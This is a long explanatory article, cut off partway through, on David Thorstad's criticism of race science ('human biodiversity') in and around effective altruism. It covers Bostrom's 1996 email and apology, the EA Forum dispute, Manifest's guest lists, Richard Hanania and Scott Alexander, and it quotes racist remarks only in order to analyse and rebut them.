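# David Thorstad's criticism of race science in and around effective altruism

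## Thorstad, his blog and the meaning of "human biodiversity"

David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University and a persistent critic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Most of his criticism concerns what the movement's thinkers say about the far future. A smaller part, on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, concerns race. Thorstad argues that the movement and the circles around it have accommodated race science, particularly the belief that races differ by nature in traits such as intelligence. Readers have argued over the posts, which name living people, some of them well known.

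### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers and donors who wanted to know which charities save the most lives for a given sum. Its members have since also put money and careers into animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety. Writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism in *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023), Hashim described the movement's core belief as the view that all people count equally. A theory that ranks races by inborn ability is in tension with that belief, even if it does not strictly contradict it.

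Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that in many decisions what matters most is the effect on the far future. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) explains the idea through the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that we live at "the hinge of history", a time when people have the means to do more good and more harm than ever before. If that is right, and if the future could hold vastly more people than the present, then reducing existential risk seems more urgent than almost anything else. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that longtermists hold, at a minimum, that the long-term future should be an important moral priority, and that many consider it by far the most important one. He mostly argues against the stronger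 view.

The rationalist community is distinct from effective altruism but shares some of its members. It formed around LessWrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Slate Star Codex* and its successor *Astral Codex Ten*. In Freethought Blogs' *Effective Altruism* (2020), an outsider with long-standing reservations about the rationalists describes effective altruism as their philanthropic spinoff and the best part of their legacy. That gives too little credit to the Oxford philosophers, who had their own reasons for starting the movement, but the two groups did develop together.

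Web traffic gives a rough measure of how much they overlap. In January 2023, Reinstein (2021) added figures to *david_reinstein's Quick takes*, a running page of short notes, for the sites that readers of the EA Forum also visit. LessWrong had the highest daily cross-visitation at 13 percent, ahead of the movement's own careers site, 80,000 Hours, at 9 percent. Alexander's two blogs were among the sites at roughly 1.5 to 5 percent. The overlap was relatively large, but most of the Forum's visitors on a given day seem not to have looked at LessWrong.

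The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the net score of their weighted votes is called karma. Karma changes over time and reflects only those who voted, so it is a poor measure of what effective altruists believe.

Distinguishing the two communities matters because evidence about a rationalist blogger is not automatically evidence about a malaria charity or its donors. In *Blog update*, his yearly report on the blog, Thorstad (2024) wrote that human biodiversity plays a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than it does among rationalists, but that it still plays an important role in some parts of the movement.

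### A critic who shares the premises

Thorstad came to longtermism more or less by accident. After a doctorate at Harvard, he took a research post at Oxford in 2020 with Hilary Greaves, then director of the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for academic research on how to do the most good. Working on longtermism was part of the job. He told Into AI Safety that he kept at it because the idea has a lot of influence and it is important to get it right. He moved to Vanderbilt in 2023, but in February 2025 the Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad* still introduced him as a senior research affiliate of the institute.

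His philosophical starting points are close to those of the people he criticises. Thorstad (2023), in *Blog update*, listed several views that he accepts or has sympathy for. They include consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; totalism, on which a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains; and fanaticism, on which a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. Many critics of effective altruism reject all of these views, but Thorstad largely grants them and still doubts both longtermism and the claim that humanity now faces high levels of existential risk. He has defended these doubts in a number of academic papers and co-edited a volume of essays on longtermism for Oxford University Press.

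Thorstad started the blog in late 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism* and renamed it within about five months. He explained to the Forum that the old title "hit much harder than I had intended" and misled readers about how serious the contents were. It also matched an earlier strand of online talk that he wanted nothing to do with. He finished moving the blog to a new domain only in 2024, by which time he was posting every two weeks instead of weekly. Its purpose is still to use academic research to drive positive change "within and around" the movement. Thorstad does not call himself an effective altruist. He prefers not to post his articles on the Forum himself because he wants some distance from its readership, but he is happy for others to post them. He said in 2023 that most of his readers were effective altruists.

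In a funding request on *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad put the blog's yearly costs at about $250 for hosting, $100 for Twitter and $200 for software that reads the posts aloud, and asked for $1,000 to cover two years. Austin Chen offered more than that within half a day. Chen wrote that, despite "many disagreements" with the work, it was good to have someone keeping effective altruist and longtermist causes honest. Chen co-founded Manifold, the prediction-market company behind the Manifest conference, which later became one of the main targets of the blog's criticism on race.

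Thorstad ranks his blog below his scholarship. He told Forum readers in 2024 that much of his academic work is "of a significantly higher quality than my blogging", and his Forum profile describes the papers as his main work and the blog as outreach. He applies a similar standard to other people. He told Into AI Safety that when he decided to write about the dangers of artificial intelligence, he was frustrated at being asked to answer forum and blog posts, which fell below the standard he wanted to respond to. Everything he has written about race in effective altruism is on the blog, and none of the five papers on longtermism that he listed in 2024 deals with the subject. The posts have not been through the kind of review he thinks important, but that is no reason to dismiss them, since their merits mostly depend on the documents they cite.

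### What the labels mean

Race science is research or argument, scientific or pseudoscientific, that people can use to justify racial inequality. This definition is close to one the philosopher Dan Hicks gives in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024). Hicks reserves the term "scientific racism" for the practice of justification, in which people appeal to the authority of science to defend inequality and colonialism.

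On Hicks's account, the word "can" means that a study may count as race science even if its author detests racism and never mentions race, since what matters is how others can use it. People accused of race science think this unfair. Hicks was answering a 2025 article by Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who defend research on inherited racial differences and deny responsibility for its misuse. The man who committed the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, had cited such research in his manifesto. Woodley of Menie and colleagues replied that blaming the researchers is somewhat like outlawing chemistry because terrorists make poisons.

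Hicks thinks the comparison fails, because words have meanings beyond what they literally state, and an author's good intentions do not control those meanings. A better test would be whether a reasonable scientist could have foreseen the use. That test seems fair for a journal article, but it has to be broadened somewhat to cover emails, conference invitations and book reviews, the sort of material Thorstad mostly writes about.

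Human biodiversity, or HBD, is the label that many believers in inborn racial differences have chosen for themselves. The phrase originally had a different meaning. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks used it as the title of a 1995 book in which he argued against treating races as natural divisions of humanity. A few years later the American journalist Steve Sailer gave the same name to an email discussion group on inherited differences between groups, and the current meaning comes from his circle. The name is clever because "biodiversity" is a conservation term for something desirable and doesn't imply ranking people.

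Hardly anyone disputes that average scores on intelligence tests differ between racial groups in the United States. The dispute is over what believers in HBD add, which is that everyday racial categories are biologically meaningful and that genes explain part or even most of the gap. The critics whom Woodley of Menie and colleagues were answering describe the research programme in similar terms, but include gaps in education, income and crime along with test scores.

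Adherents usually present themselves as following the evidence and rejecting racism. Quillette's *On the Reality of Race & the Abhorrence of Racism Part II* (2016) states both positions in its title, and it opens by arguing that residents of Japan and of the rural American South differ in temperament and psychology as well as in religion and custom. Defenders commonly add that a difference in averages implies no inferiority, and they can point out that equal moral worth never depended on equal test scores. The point about moral worth is philosophically correct, but it does not settle what happens when claims of group differences circulate in societies that have long treated people worse on exactly these grounds.

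More recently the tone has turned triumphant. Winegard (2026), in *Human Biodiversity's Genteel Revolution*, describes a revolution that is going mainstream while disowning its forebears, and gives much of the credit to a 2018 article in *The New York Times* by the Harvard geneticist David Reich. Reich's article only partly supports that movement. It argued that geneticists should stop denying the possibility of average differences between populations, but it also called it unfounded and irresponsible to claim that genetic research was bearing out traditional racial stereotypes.

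Scientific societies have taken clearer positions. The American Society of Human Genetics said in 2018 that genetics does not support dividing humans into biologically distinct subcategories. It explained that most human variation is distributed in gradients, so populations have no sharp boundaries, although self-identified race correlates with some of that variation. The main American association of physical anthropologists stated in 2019 that humans are not divided into distinct continental types or racial genetic clusters. Philosophers still disagree about whether races are biological, social or unreal, and *Metaphysics of Race* (Kalewold 2024) surveys the debate. But the view that race has a biological basis does not by itself support any conclusion about intelligence.

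The societies' statements most directly address the idea that races are natural units. They do not by themselves rule out every possible average difference between loosely bounded groups. Test scores rose in many countries through much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes to be responsible. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, shows that environment alone can shift a whole population's average by as much as the gaps in dispute, though it does not identify the cause of any particular gap. No genetic study has established that genes produce the racial gap in test scores, and people who assert this with confidence go well beyond the evidence.

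Hicks's *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* contrasts how disciplines treat such work. Societies in anthropology and human genetics have condemned racist research, while behaviour genetics and cognitive psychology, in Hicks's view, cling to a narrow idea of academic freedom. Hicks is a partisan and wants the scientific community to marginalise racist researchers on moral grounds, whatever the quality of their data. The paper is still useful for showing that believers in inborn differences have published regularly in mainstream journals while complaining for decades of a taboo. Two of them, according to Hicks, reply that the taboo shows in how much controversy the work arouses, though this is a different complaint.

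Thorstad calls HBD "the latest iteration of modern race science." The label is easy to defend under Hicks's definition, since anyone who wants to justify inequality can use HBD to do so. Thorstad also means it as a condemnation, and adherents take it as one.

### Two series of posts

Thorstad's writing on race falls into two series that are easy to confuse. *Belonging* is about who feels welcome in effective altruism and who feels marginalised or mistreated, though its fourth part is not about race. He began it after a racist email that Nick Bostrom wrote in 1996 came to light in January 2023. Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher who did much to establish existential risk as a subject. *Human biodiversity*, which started the following year, is about how far the idea of human biodiversity has spread. It has so far covered Manifest, the political writer Richard Hanania and the rationalists' favourite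 websites.

| Series | Part | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging | 1 | January–May 2023 | The Bostrom email |
| Belonging | 2 | January–May 2023 | The community's reaction to it |
| Belonging | 3 | January–May 2023 | Prospects for reform |
| Belonging | 4 | January–May 2023 | *TIME* magazine's report on sexual harassment and abuse |
| Human biodiversity | 1 | First half of 2024 | Introduction |
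| Human biodiversity | 2 | 27 June 2024 | Manifest 2023 and 2024 |
| Human biodiversity | 3 | June–October 2024 | Richard Hanania |
| Human biodiversity | 4 | 31 October 2024 | Scott Alexander |
| Human biodiversity | 7 | 18 April 2025 | LessWrong |

Thorstad hoped to finish the older series quickly, and at the end of 2024 he was "very happy" that it had not grown that year. He planned a long run for the newer one. After Alexander, he meant to spend several posts on the communities around *Astral Codex Ten* and LessWrong before turning to traditional effective altruist venues such as the Forum. The early parts therefore deal mainly with people and communities near the movement. In *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, Gaensbauer (2024) shared the post about Alexander on the Forum and told readers that the subject "isn't typical fare for EA", though prominent people in or near the movement had taken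 an interest in it over the years.

Thorstad's stated aim for the series is to discuss the impact of HBD on effective altruism and adjacent communities, along with the harm done by "debating and propounding" race science. Refuting HBD is not part of that aim. Impact can be at least partly established from documents, such as records of who invited whom or who praised which book. Harm is harder to establish, since it takes evidence of what happened to people as a result, or a good argument about what is likely to happen. Many rationalists will object to the word "debating", because it counts the debate itself among the harms. They tend to value what they call decoupling, the habit of judging a claim apart from its social context, its likely effects and the person who makes it, and people with that habit see open debate as the way to expose false ideas.

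## Bostrom's 1996 email, the 2023 apology and the dispute on the EA Forum

The email that led Thorstad to start *Belonging* was, in effect, about decoupling. In 1996 Nick Bostrom was a student in London who occasionally posted to Extropians, an unmoderated mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to improve the human body and extend life. In a thread about offensive ways of communicating, the 23-year-old wrote that he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter on Bostrom's career at Oxford. He added that the more repugnant a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was correct.

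Bostrom's example was a sentence to the effect that black people are more stupid than white people. "I like that sentence and think it is true," he wrote. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly, but that from what he had read, he thought it probable that they had a lower average IQ than humanity in general. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to put that hatred into words.

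Some of Bostrom's defenders on the EA Forum pointed out, fairly, that he was being provocative in order to warn against this kind of bluntness. But he also endorsed the sentence, and it is a poor example of objective speech. Two groups can differ in their average scores while most of their members' scores overlap, and flatly stating that one group is "more stupid" hides this.

His defenders also noted that an American Psychological Association task force reported that year on a gap of about 15 points between the average scores of black and white Americans. The task force found no support for a genetic explanation and concluded that "no one knows what causes this differential". The claim about scores was therefore respectable in 1996 if Bostrom meant Americans, but he had compared black people with all of humanity, and the American figures could not support that comparison.

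Bostrom says he apologised on the list within 24 hours. In January 2023 a Forum user linked to an old message that seemed to be this apology, and another user, David Mears, thought it was embarrassing for Bostrom to call it an apology. Others doubted that anyone could sincerely reject a view a day after calling it true. People argued about the value of the first apology, but few seem to have denied that he had sent something.

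Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email in the list's archives. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it and decided to do so first. His *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, reproduced the message and explained that he wanted to get ahead of "smear campaigns". Anders Sandberg, a colleague at Oxford, posted the document to Twitter for him.

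Bostrom wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email from 26 years ago." He called the slur repulsive and said the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". The word "then" is hard to take at face value, since he had written at the time that he thought the sentence was true. Perhaps he meant that he had never felt the contempt the email conveyed, but he did not explain.

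Bostrom then said he thinks it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this a moral travesty and said he had given many thousands of pounds to charities that fight it, including the Iodine Global Network, GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance. The Iodine Global Network is closely relevant to his argument, because iodine deficiency early in life can impair mental development.

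Bostrom also asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. He took no position, saying that this was not his area of expertise and that he had no particular interest in it. He would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". (Epigenetic factors change how genes work without altering the DNA sequence.) He seems to have assumed that groups do differ and that their environments are at least part of the reason.

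The last topic was eugenics, which Bostrom said he did not support "as the term is commonly understood". He favours giving parents wide choice over the genetic screening of embryos, including for some purposes that count as enhancement. Critics were already connecting the racist email with eugenics. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* mentioned that some had called longtermist thought eugenicist, in particular because of Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", which are supposed to lower a population's inherited abilities over the generations.

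### Thorstad's objection and the right not to know

Thorstad's three posts on the affair discuss the email, then the community's reaction, then reform. This order makes sense because the email is mostly evidence about one student in 1996, and it becomes a problem for effective altruism only if the movement responded badly in 2023 or if its leading thinkers still hold similar views.

In the most detailed reply to Thorstad on the Forum, a commenter disputed several of his claims. According to the commenter's quotations, Thorstad placed the claim about average IQ in "a long history of racist pseudoscience" and wrote that it must be rejected. The commenter complained that he cited no evidence that the averages are equal, and thought he had turned immediately to genetic explanations and ignored the possibility that poverty or poor schooling produces a gap. More generally, the commenter argued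 that it is wrong to condemn people for saying they don't know whether an idea is true, or for not picking a side.

The complaint about averages has some merit. If Thorstad meant that the gap in American test scores is itself pseudoscience, he was wrong. But the grammar of the quoted passage suggests that he was referring to several claims together, and the inference from test scores to inborn stupidity is pseudoscience.

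The general principle is harder to rebut. Saying "I don't know" is usually a virtue, and academics who pronounce on subjects outside their field do plenty of harm. Bostrom's answer was also accurate, if incomplete, since the evidence does not rule out every possible genetic contribution. If everyone had to deny such a contribution, whatever they thought of the evidence, the denials would be worthless.

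One response is that an apology was the wrong place for the question. In *John Stuart Mill and the future of Effective Altruism*, published in The Common Reader, Henry Oliver argued that Bostrom's opinion of the current research is irrelevant when he is "apologising for making racist remarks". He thought effective altruists had forgotten the wider world, and quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's warning that a movement with large ambitions needs people to trust its intentions and character. This is persuasive as advice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A Forum commenter replied to similar criticism that Bostrom could hardly have avoided the topic, because he had raised it himself in 1996.

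That observation points to the best answer to Bostrom's defenders. If he had to return to the topic, he should have addressed his own earlier claim. In 1996 he told the list what he thought probable based on his reading. If he lacks the expertise to judge such matters now, he also lacked it then, and he could have said so. He could have added that nobody has shown that genes cause any racial gap. Neither statement would have required him to claim knowledge he didn't have.

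Bostrom's defenders can still point out that "completely repudiate", read literally, covers everything in the email, including the claim about IQ. But the later paragraph on genes reopens part of the subject, and many readers came away unsure what he had taken back. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of the apology than of Bostrom himself. Leaving the genetic question open is weak evidence of what Bostrom believes about race, but it was a real defect in a document meant to reassure the people he had insulted.

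### The Centre's statement and the protest against it

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded on 12 January 2023 with a statement that Hashim posted to the Forum. The Centre condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", called his language racist and objected to his "callous discussion" of ideas that had harmed black people. The one-paragraph statement did not link to the email or the apology, or mention that the email was 26 years old.

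Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, protested the next morning. He said the statement had made him feel more alienated from effective altruism than almost anything else the Centre had produced. He complained partly that it was unclear whether the Centre was condemning the email or the apology, which he thought seemed quite reasonable. He also denied that "all people count equally" is a core belief of the movement. He thought that people count roughly equally because their minds are similar, and that if populations differed greatly in the relevant ways, effective altruists would face a real moral dilemma. He expected any such differences to be small and not to match the old racist categories.

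Amber Dawn, another Forum user, replied that counting equally means one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. On this reading, which is the usual one, no discovery about IQ could make anyone count for less. Even on Habryka's view, test scores would matter only if they tracked a person's capacity for happiness or suffering, and there is little reason to think they do.

Hashim apologised on 20 January. He explained that he had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists and that posting it to the Forum was a mistake. He said he had meant it as a reaction to the original email and had not intended to imply that Bostrom rejected the equal worth of people. He was still glad that the Centre had said something, because he thought members needed to hear that it cared about inclusion.

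At least one outsider agreed with him about that. A user called britomart, who gave to GiveDirectly but had no formal tie to the movement, would have taken silence as approval. Another user asked how a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the less fortunate, mostly in Africa, could have a racism problem. Britomart answered that someone can send aid to Africa and still believe that black people are less intelligent. That seems right, because the spending is good evidence against hatred or indifference but has little bearing on what donors believe about the people they help.

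The thread then turned into an argument about human biodiversity itself. One commenter asserted, without giving figures, that "a pretty large fraction of engaged EAs" believe in it. Bob Jacobs posted a long list of reasons not to believe in it, including that "African" is a poor genetic category because Africans are genetically more diverse than everyone else combined. A newcomer to the Forum replied that lists like this had pushed him towards the belief, because he found the arguments inconsistent. Thorstad counts debating race science among its harms, so he would see the exchange as a good example of the problem, though a committed decoupler would see it as people testing a claim in the open.

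### Banu, "epistemic integrity" and the votes

The highest-karma post on the affair was *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) by Habiba Banu, a critic of the apology. She wrote that the email would have been offensive in the 1990s and is offensive now. She found it "pretty reasonable to be mistrustful" of someone who espouses views that people throughout history have used to justify terrible things, even when the language is polite. She also said she would be upset to belong to a community where people discussed race and intelligence without empathy and rigour, or where such views were common. Her point about mistrust concerns what a reader can sensibly infer from a few paragraphs by a stranger, given the history, and doesn't depend on proving that Bostrom is a racist.

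Bostrom's defenders often appealed to "epistemic integrity", meaning a refusal to placate people by professing beliefs you don't hold. A commenter under Banu's post said the real issue was whether it was "Bostrom's job to lie about his view of an ambiguous evidence base". Nobody should want him to lie, but the commenter assumed that any fuller apology would have been dishonest.

Others defended Bostrom on grounds of temperament. A commenter with Asperger's warned that the movement was becoming intolerant of people who struggle to pick up on social cues, who had helped to create it. An autistic commenter disagreed, saying that uncensored discussion of race and IQ made him feel "sick, and anxious" and did not make him feel more welcome. He also agreed that Bostrom could not have overlooked the taboo, because his email was about it. One user thought that decouplers and everyone else could no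 longer share a website and that the community should split.

The user titotal asked in a post whether effective altruism understands how to apologise for things. A commenter who appreciated Thorstad's criticism suggested a workshop or a critical white paper on whether the movement and longtermism suffer from racism. On 4 March 2023 an anonymous account called on Bostrom to step down as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he had founded in 2005. A link under Hashim's statement shows that post with 91 points, and it later gained a few more.

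The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page collects the main posts. About three years after the dispute, their scores included the following.

| Post | Author | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email" | Habiba Banu | 231 | 53 |
| My Thoughts on Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email" | Cinera | 156 | 35 |
| Does EA understand how to apologize for things? | titotal | 151 | 48 |
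| Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI | BostromAnonAccount | 97 | 94 |
| Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology | Lizka | 79 | 211 |
| CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email | Shakeel Hashim | 12 | 155 |
| Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks | Ives Parr | −2 | 0 |

The scores in the table are weak evidence that Bostrom's critics won the dispute. A net score of 12 might come from a dozen mild approvals or from hundreds of votes that nearly cancelled out. The 155 comments suggest something closer to the latter, and people could have disliked the Centre's statement for opposite reasons. In one undated copy of that thread, Habryka's protest had a score of 177 and Amber Dawn's reply to it had 187.

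The moderators opened a single discussion thread and marked other posts on the subject as "Personal Blog", which kept them off the front page for readers who had not opted in to seeing such posts. They warned that many people had created accounts that week to vote and comment, and that people with strong feelings about human biodiversity sometimes vote in organised groups. The numbers show that both criticism and defence of Bostrom had plenty of support on the Forum, but not how many effective altruists agreed with either.

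### Oxford's investigation and the end of the institute

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty of Philosophy investigated him. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. Some staff disapproved of the apology, and a former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

According to Bostrom, the university reached its conclusion on 10 August 2023. He added an extract from it to the document containing his apology. In the extract, the university tells him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believes his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the extract, which contains an ellipsis, and Oxford's full reasoning is not public. This is the only formal finding on the matter and it clearly favours him, but it concerns his character and sincerity, so it does not settle Thorstad's complaint about what the apology left out.

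Bostrom went back to his duties, but the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision and says he was told it had not, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

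The chronology mostly supports that answer. The university froze hiring in late 2020, more than two years before the email became public, and also froze fundraising. Staff said that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management, and the letter eventually reached the faculty. By June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

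No public document ties the closure to the email. The affair could still have hurt the institute indirectly. It damaged the institute's reputation, which had already suffered from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major longtermist donor. The suspension also removed the director for months when the institute badly needed to negotiate. Ough reports that the university refused to discuss the institute's position with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director.

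## Manifest, Richard Hanania and Scott Alexander

In June 2024, two months after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, effective altruists were arguing about race again, this time over the guest list of Manifest, a yearly conference for people who like prediction markets. Users of these markets bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. The conference takes place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. Thorstad started his series on human biodiversity within a week of the event. Transgender Map's *Richard Hanania*, a profile of the political writer, lists Part 1 under 13 June and the part about Hanania under 23 August.

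### Four years of guests

Thorstad later brought his complaint up to date in a Forum comment, replying to someone who had been to Manifest. Thorstad gave these examples.

| Year | Guests Thorstad objects to |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Richard Hanania, whose talk became a book signing after protests; Jonathan Anomaly |
| 2024 | Hanania and Anomaly as special guests; talks by Anomaly, Brian Chau, Razib Khan and Stephen Hsu |
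| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux |
| 2026 | Khan, Hsu and Cremieux |

He added that Curtis Yarvin hosted an unofficial afterparty in 2024. Yarvin is the best-known writer of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality.

The people in the table are a varied group. Anomaly is a philosopher who published a paper called "Defending eugenics" in 2018. Khan is a geneticist who mostly writes about ancient DNA and human history. Hsu is a physicist who co-founded a company that screens embryos. He resigned as Michigan State University's vice-president for research in 2020 after protests over his statements on race and genetics, and said his critics had misrepresented him. Cremieux is the pen name of a blogger who writes about genetics and intelligence. Chau came to Manifest to argue for speeding up AI in a debate with a campaigner who wants to pause it.

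The list mostly matches the organisers' records. All five of the 2024 names appear among that year's featured speakers. For 2025, Manifest's website listed Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux under "good odds", below the guests whose attendance it gave as 100 percent. This shows that the organisers hoped they would attend, but not that they spoke. Khan's 2026 session is available as an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026*. The podcast is unrelated to the company Manifold, which started Manifest. Khan and Hsu talked about Bronze Age migrations, embryo screening and the state of universities, and turned to "controversies" in the last few minutes.

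Thorstad's list therefore gives a good idea of who was there but almost no idea of what they talked about. He would probably reply that a featured slot raises a person's standing whatever they talk about. That is plausible, but it is a claim about status, and it would apply even to a guest who never mentioned race at the event.

### The organiser's defence

Austin Chen, the Manifold co-founder who later gave money to Thorstad's blog, answered the critics a few days after the 2024 event in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (Chen, 2024). He took the word "racist" from an article in *The Guardian* and a review on the Forum. He said he had invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests himself and that anyone who was angry should be angry with him. He looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would appeal to attendees. Hanania had run a forecasting competition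 with Manifold and written to a federal regulator in support of a prediction market. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" but thought there was more to him than provocation.

Chen also listed all 57 featured speakers, including the election forecaster Nate Silver, the philosopher Agnes Callard and several AI safety researchers. The five people Thorstad objects to made up about 9 percent of the list.

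Even a few speakers can change who attends. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, the anonymous reviewer found people extremely friendly but thought the controversial guests had attracted a significant number of attendees who came mainly for those guests' topics, most prominently eugenics.

Sign-ups for the Saturday sessions give this some support. A Forum commenter noted that 86 people had signed up for a session by Gene Smith, who writes about the genetic enhancement of embryos, the most in that slot. Khan's session had 76 sign-ups and Anomaly's had 60, each the second most in its slot. These sessions were clearly popular, but a parent can want to screen embryos for disease without believing anything about race, and the sign-ups don't distinguish between the two interests.

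Chen's best point is that he invited people for what they could add, and nothing in his account suggests that he wanted racists. This point does not fully answer the complaint, and he seems to have known that. A couple of months before the event, he and his co-organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. He worried about "an evaporative cooling effect", in which edgy guests drive reasonable ones away, and tried to balance the edgy guests with people who were "warm, kind and gracious".

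At least one reasonable guest stayed away. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank commented that he would normally be very enthusiastic about Manifest, but did not want to come and help "balance out" someone like Hanania. Another commenter, who had been on Hanania's podcast, would rather lose the forecaster than let him use his reputation to keep Hanania out. So the organisers could not avoid excluding someone, and by inviting Hanania they lost a guest who knew a great deal about the conference's subject.

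### How far Manifest belongs to effective altruism

The same reviewer said that few effective altruists attended and that the events were "very rationalist-coded". Chen said the purpose was to spread prediction markets to people in other fields. Neither presented Manifest as an effective altruist conference, and the movement has its own conference series, EA Global.

Manifest still had links to effective altruism. The featured speakers included Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder. Chen mentioned a short list of people he would not have admitted because of past infractions "in the rationality and EA communities". The organisers evidently saw those communities as close enough to share information about misconduct. Chen also used the EA Forum to defend himself against the criticism.

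Manifest is best described as a rationalist and forecasting event that some effective altruists attend. Its guest lists are good evidence for Thorstad's claims about "adjacent communities" but weak evidence about effective altruism itself. Thorstad draws the same distinction when he says HBD matters less in much of the movement than among rationalists.

### Hanania's past and his later tweets

Hanania drew more of the criticism than anyone else at Manifest. In August 2023, a month before the first conference, *HuffPost* reported that around 2010 he had written for white nationalist and other far-right websites under the name Richard Hoste. Hanania admitted it and wrote that he now found many of his old beliefs repulsive. He attributed them partly to his unhappiness as a young man.

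If that were all, the case for letting him speak would be fairly strong, since a community that never accepts a recantation gives people no reason to recant. His critics say he has not changed enough, and they mostly point to tweets from May 2023, more than a decade after the Hoste period. The forecaster commented under Chen's post that Hanania had called black people animals and wanted mass surveillance of them to reduce crime. The first tweet was about the arrest of Daniel Penny, a white man who had killed Jordan Neely, a homeless black man, on the New York subway.

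One of Hanania's defenders replied that he had meant "woke activists". Another Forum user asked Hanania himself, who reportedly said that he meant criminals and "those who are apologists for crimes". He added, "Yes, I know how it looks", and said he had written the tweet without thinking, while emotional. His explanation is possible, but it differs from his defender's, and a third commenter thought it was not the natural reading. It also addresses only the word "animals". Singling out black people for surveillance is a racial policy on its face, and his comments about the Penny arrest don't address that.

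Hanania's critics were careless too. The forecaster first accused him of thinking that using they/them pronouns is worse than genocide. Other users who had read the essay quoted Hanania calling his own priorities "deranged" because pronouns upset him more than far greater evils do. The forecaster apologised for misreading it but kept his objection to the tweets. The charges have to be assessed separately, since the one about the essay was weak and the one about the tweets was strong.

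The argument returned in 2025, when an interview with Chen appeared on the Forum. A commenter on *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF* complained that Chen had illustrated Hanania's growth with his support for animal welfare rather than the more obvious example, his denunciation of his old work. "Nobody is arguing he used to be racist against shrimp", the commenter wrote. The commenter added that the other speakers were controversial because they "routinely endorse human biodiversity" (HBD), not because of their views on embryo selection, as Chen had said. Chen agreed that the denunciation was the better example. He also said that he knew "approximately nothing about HBD" and was not sure what the term meant. This makes bad faith less likely, but by then the subject had dominated criticism of his conference for about a year, and he was preparing to host several of the same people again.

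### A call to condemn race science

Soon after Manifest 2024, a Forum user who felt ashamed to be known as an effective altruist in polite society asked the movement to condemn race science. The user saw a trend of tolerating it, from the reaction to Bostrom's email to the defence of Hanania's invitation.

Jonathan Paulson objected that the post broke its own proposed rule against discussing race science on the Forum. He also saw a tension between publicly disavowing something and never talking about it, because "normally taking stances invites discussion". The Centre for Effective Altruism's one-paragraph statement on Bostrom in 2023 supports his point, since it led to a long argument about whether HBD is true. But an organisation can do both by stating its position and then declining to host the debate. Thorstad does roughly this on his blog, where he has closed comments on every post in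 the series.

### The evidence about Scott Alexander

Alexander was also on Chen's list of featured speakers, but his ties to effective altruism go well beyond Manifest. He has written about the movement for years, and many of its members found it through his blogs. One LessWrong reader who disliked Part 4 complained that Thorstad had spent half of it establishing this connection, which the reader thought nobody would deny.

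The most contentious evidence is an email that Alexander allegedly sent in 2014 to the blogger Topher Brennan, who published it in 2021. The writer says that HBD is probably partly correct, or at least not provably wrong, and asks Brennan to tell no one. He also explains why he reads neoreactionaries, whose output he considers mostly garbage with a few nuggets of gold. Thorstad opened Part 4 with a quotation from the email, then reproduced it in full and drew six implications.

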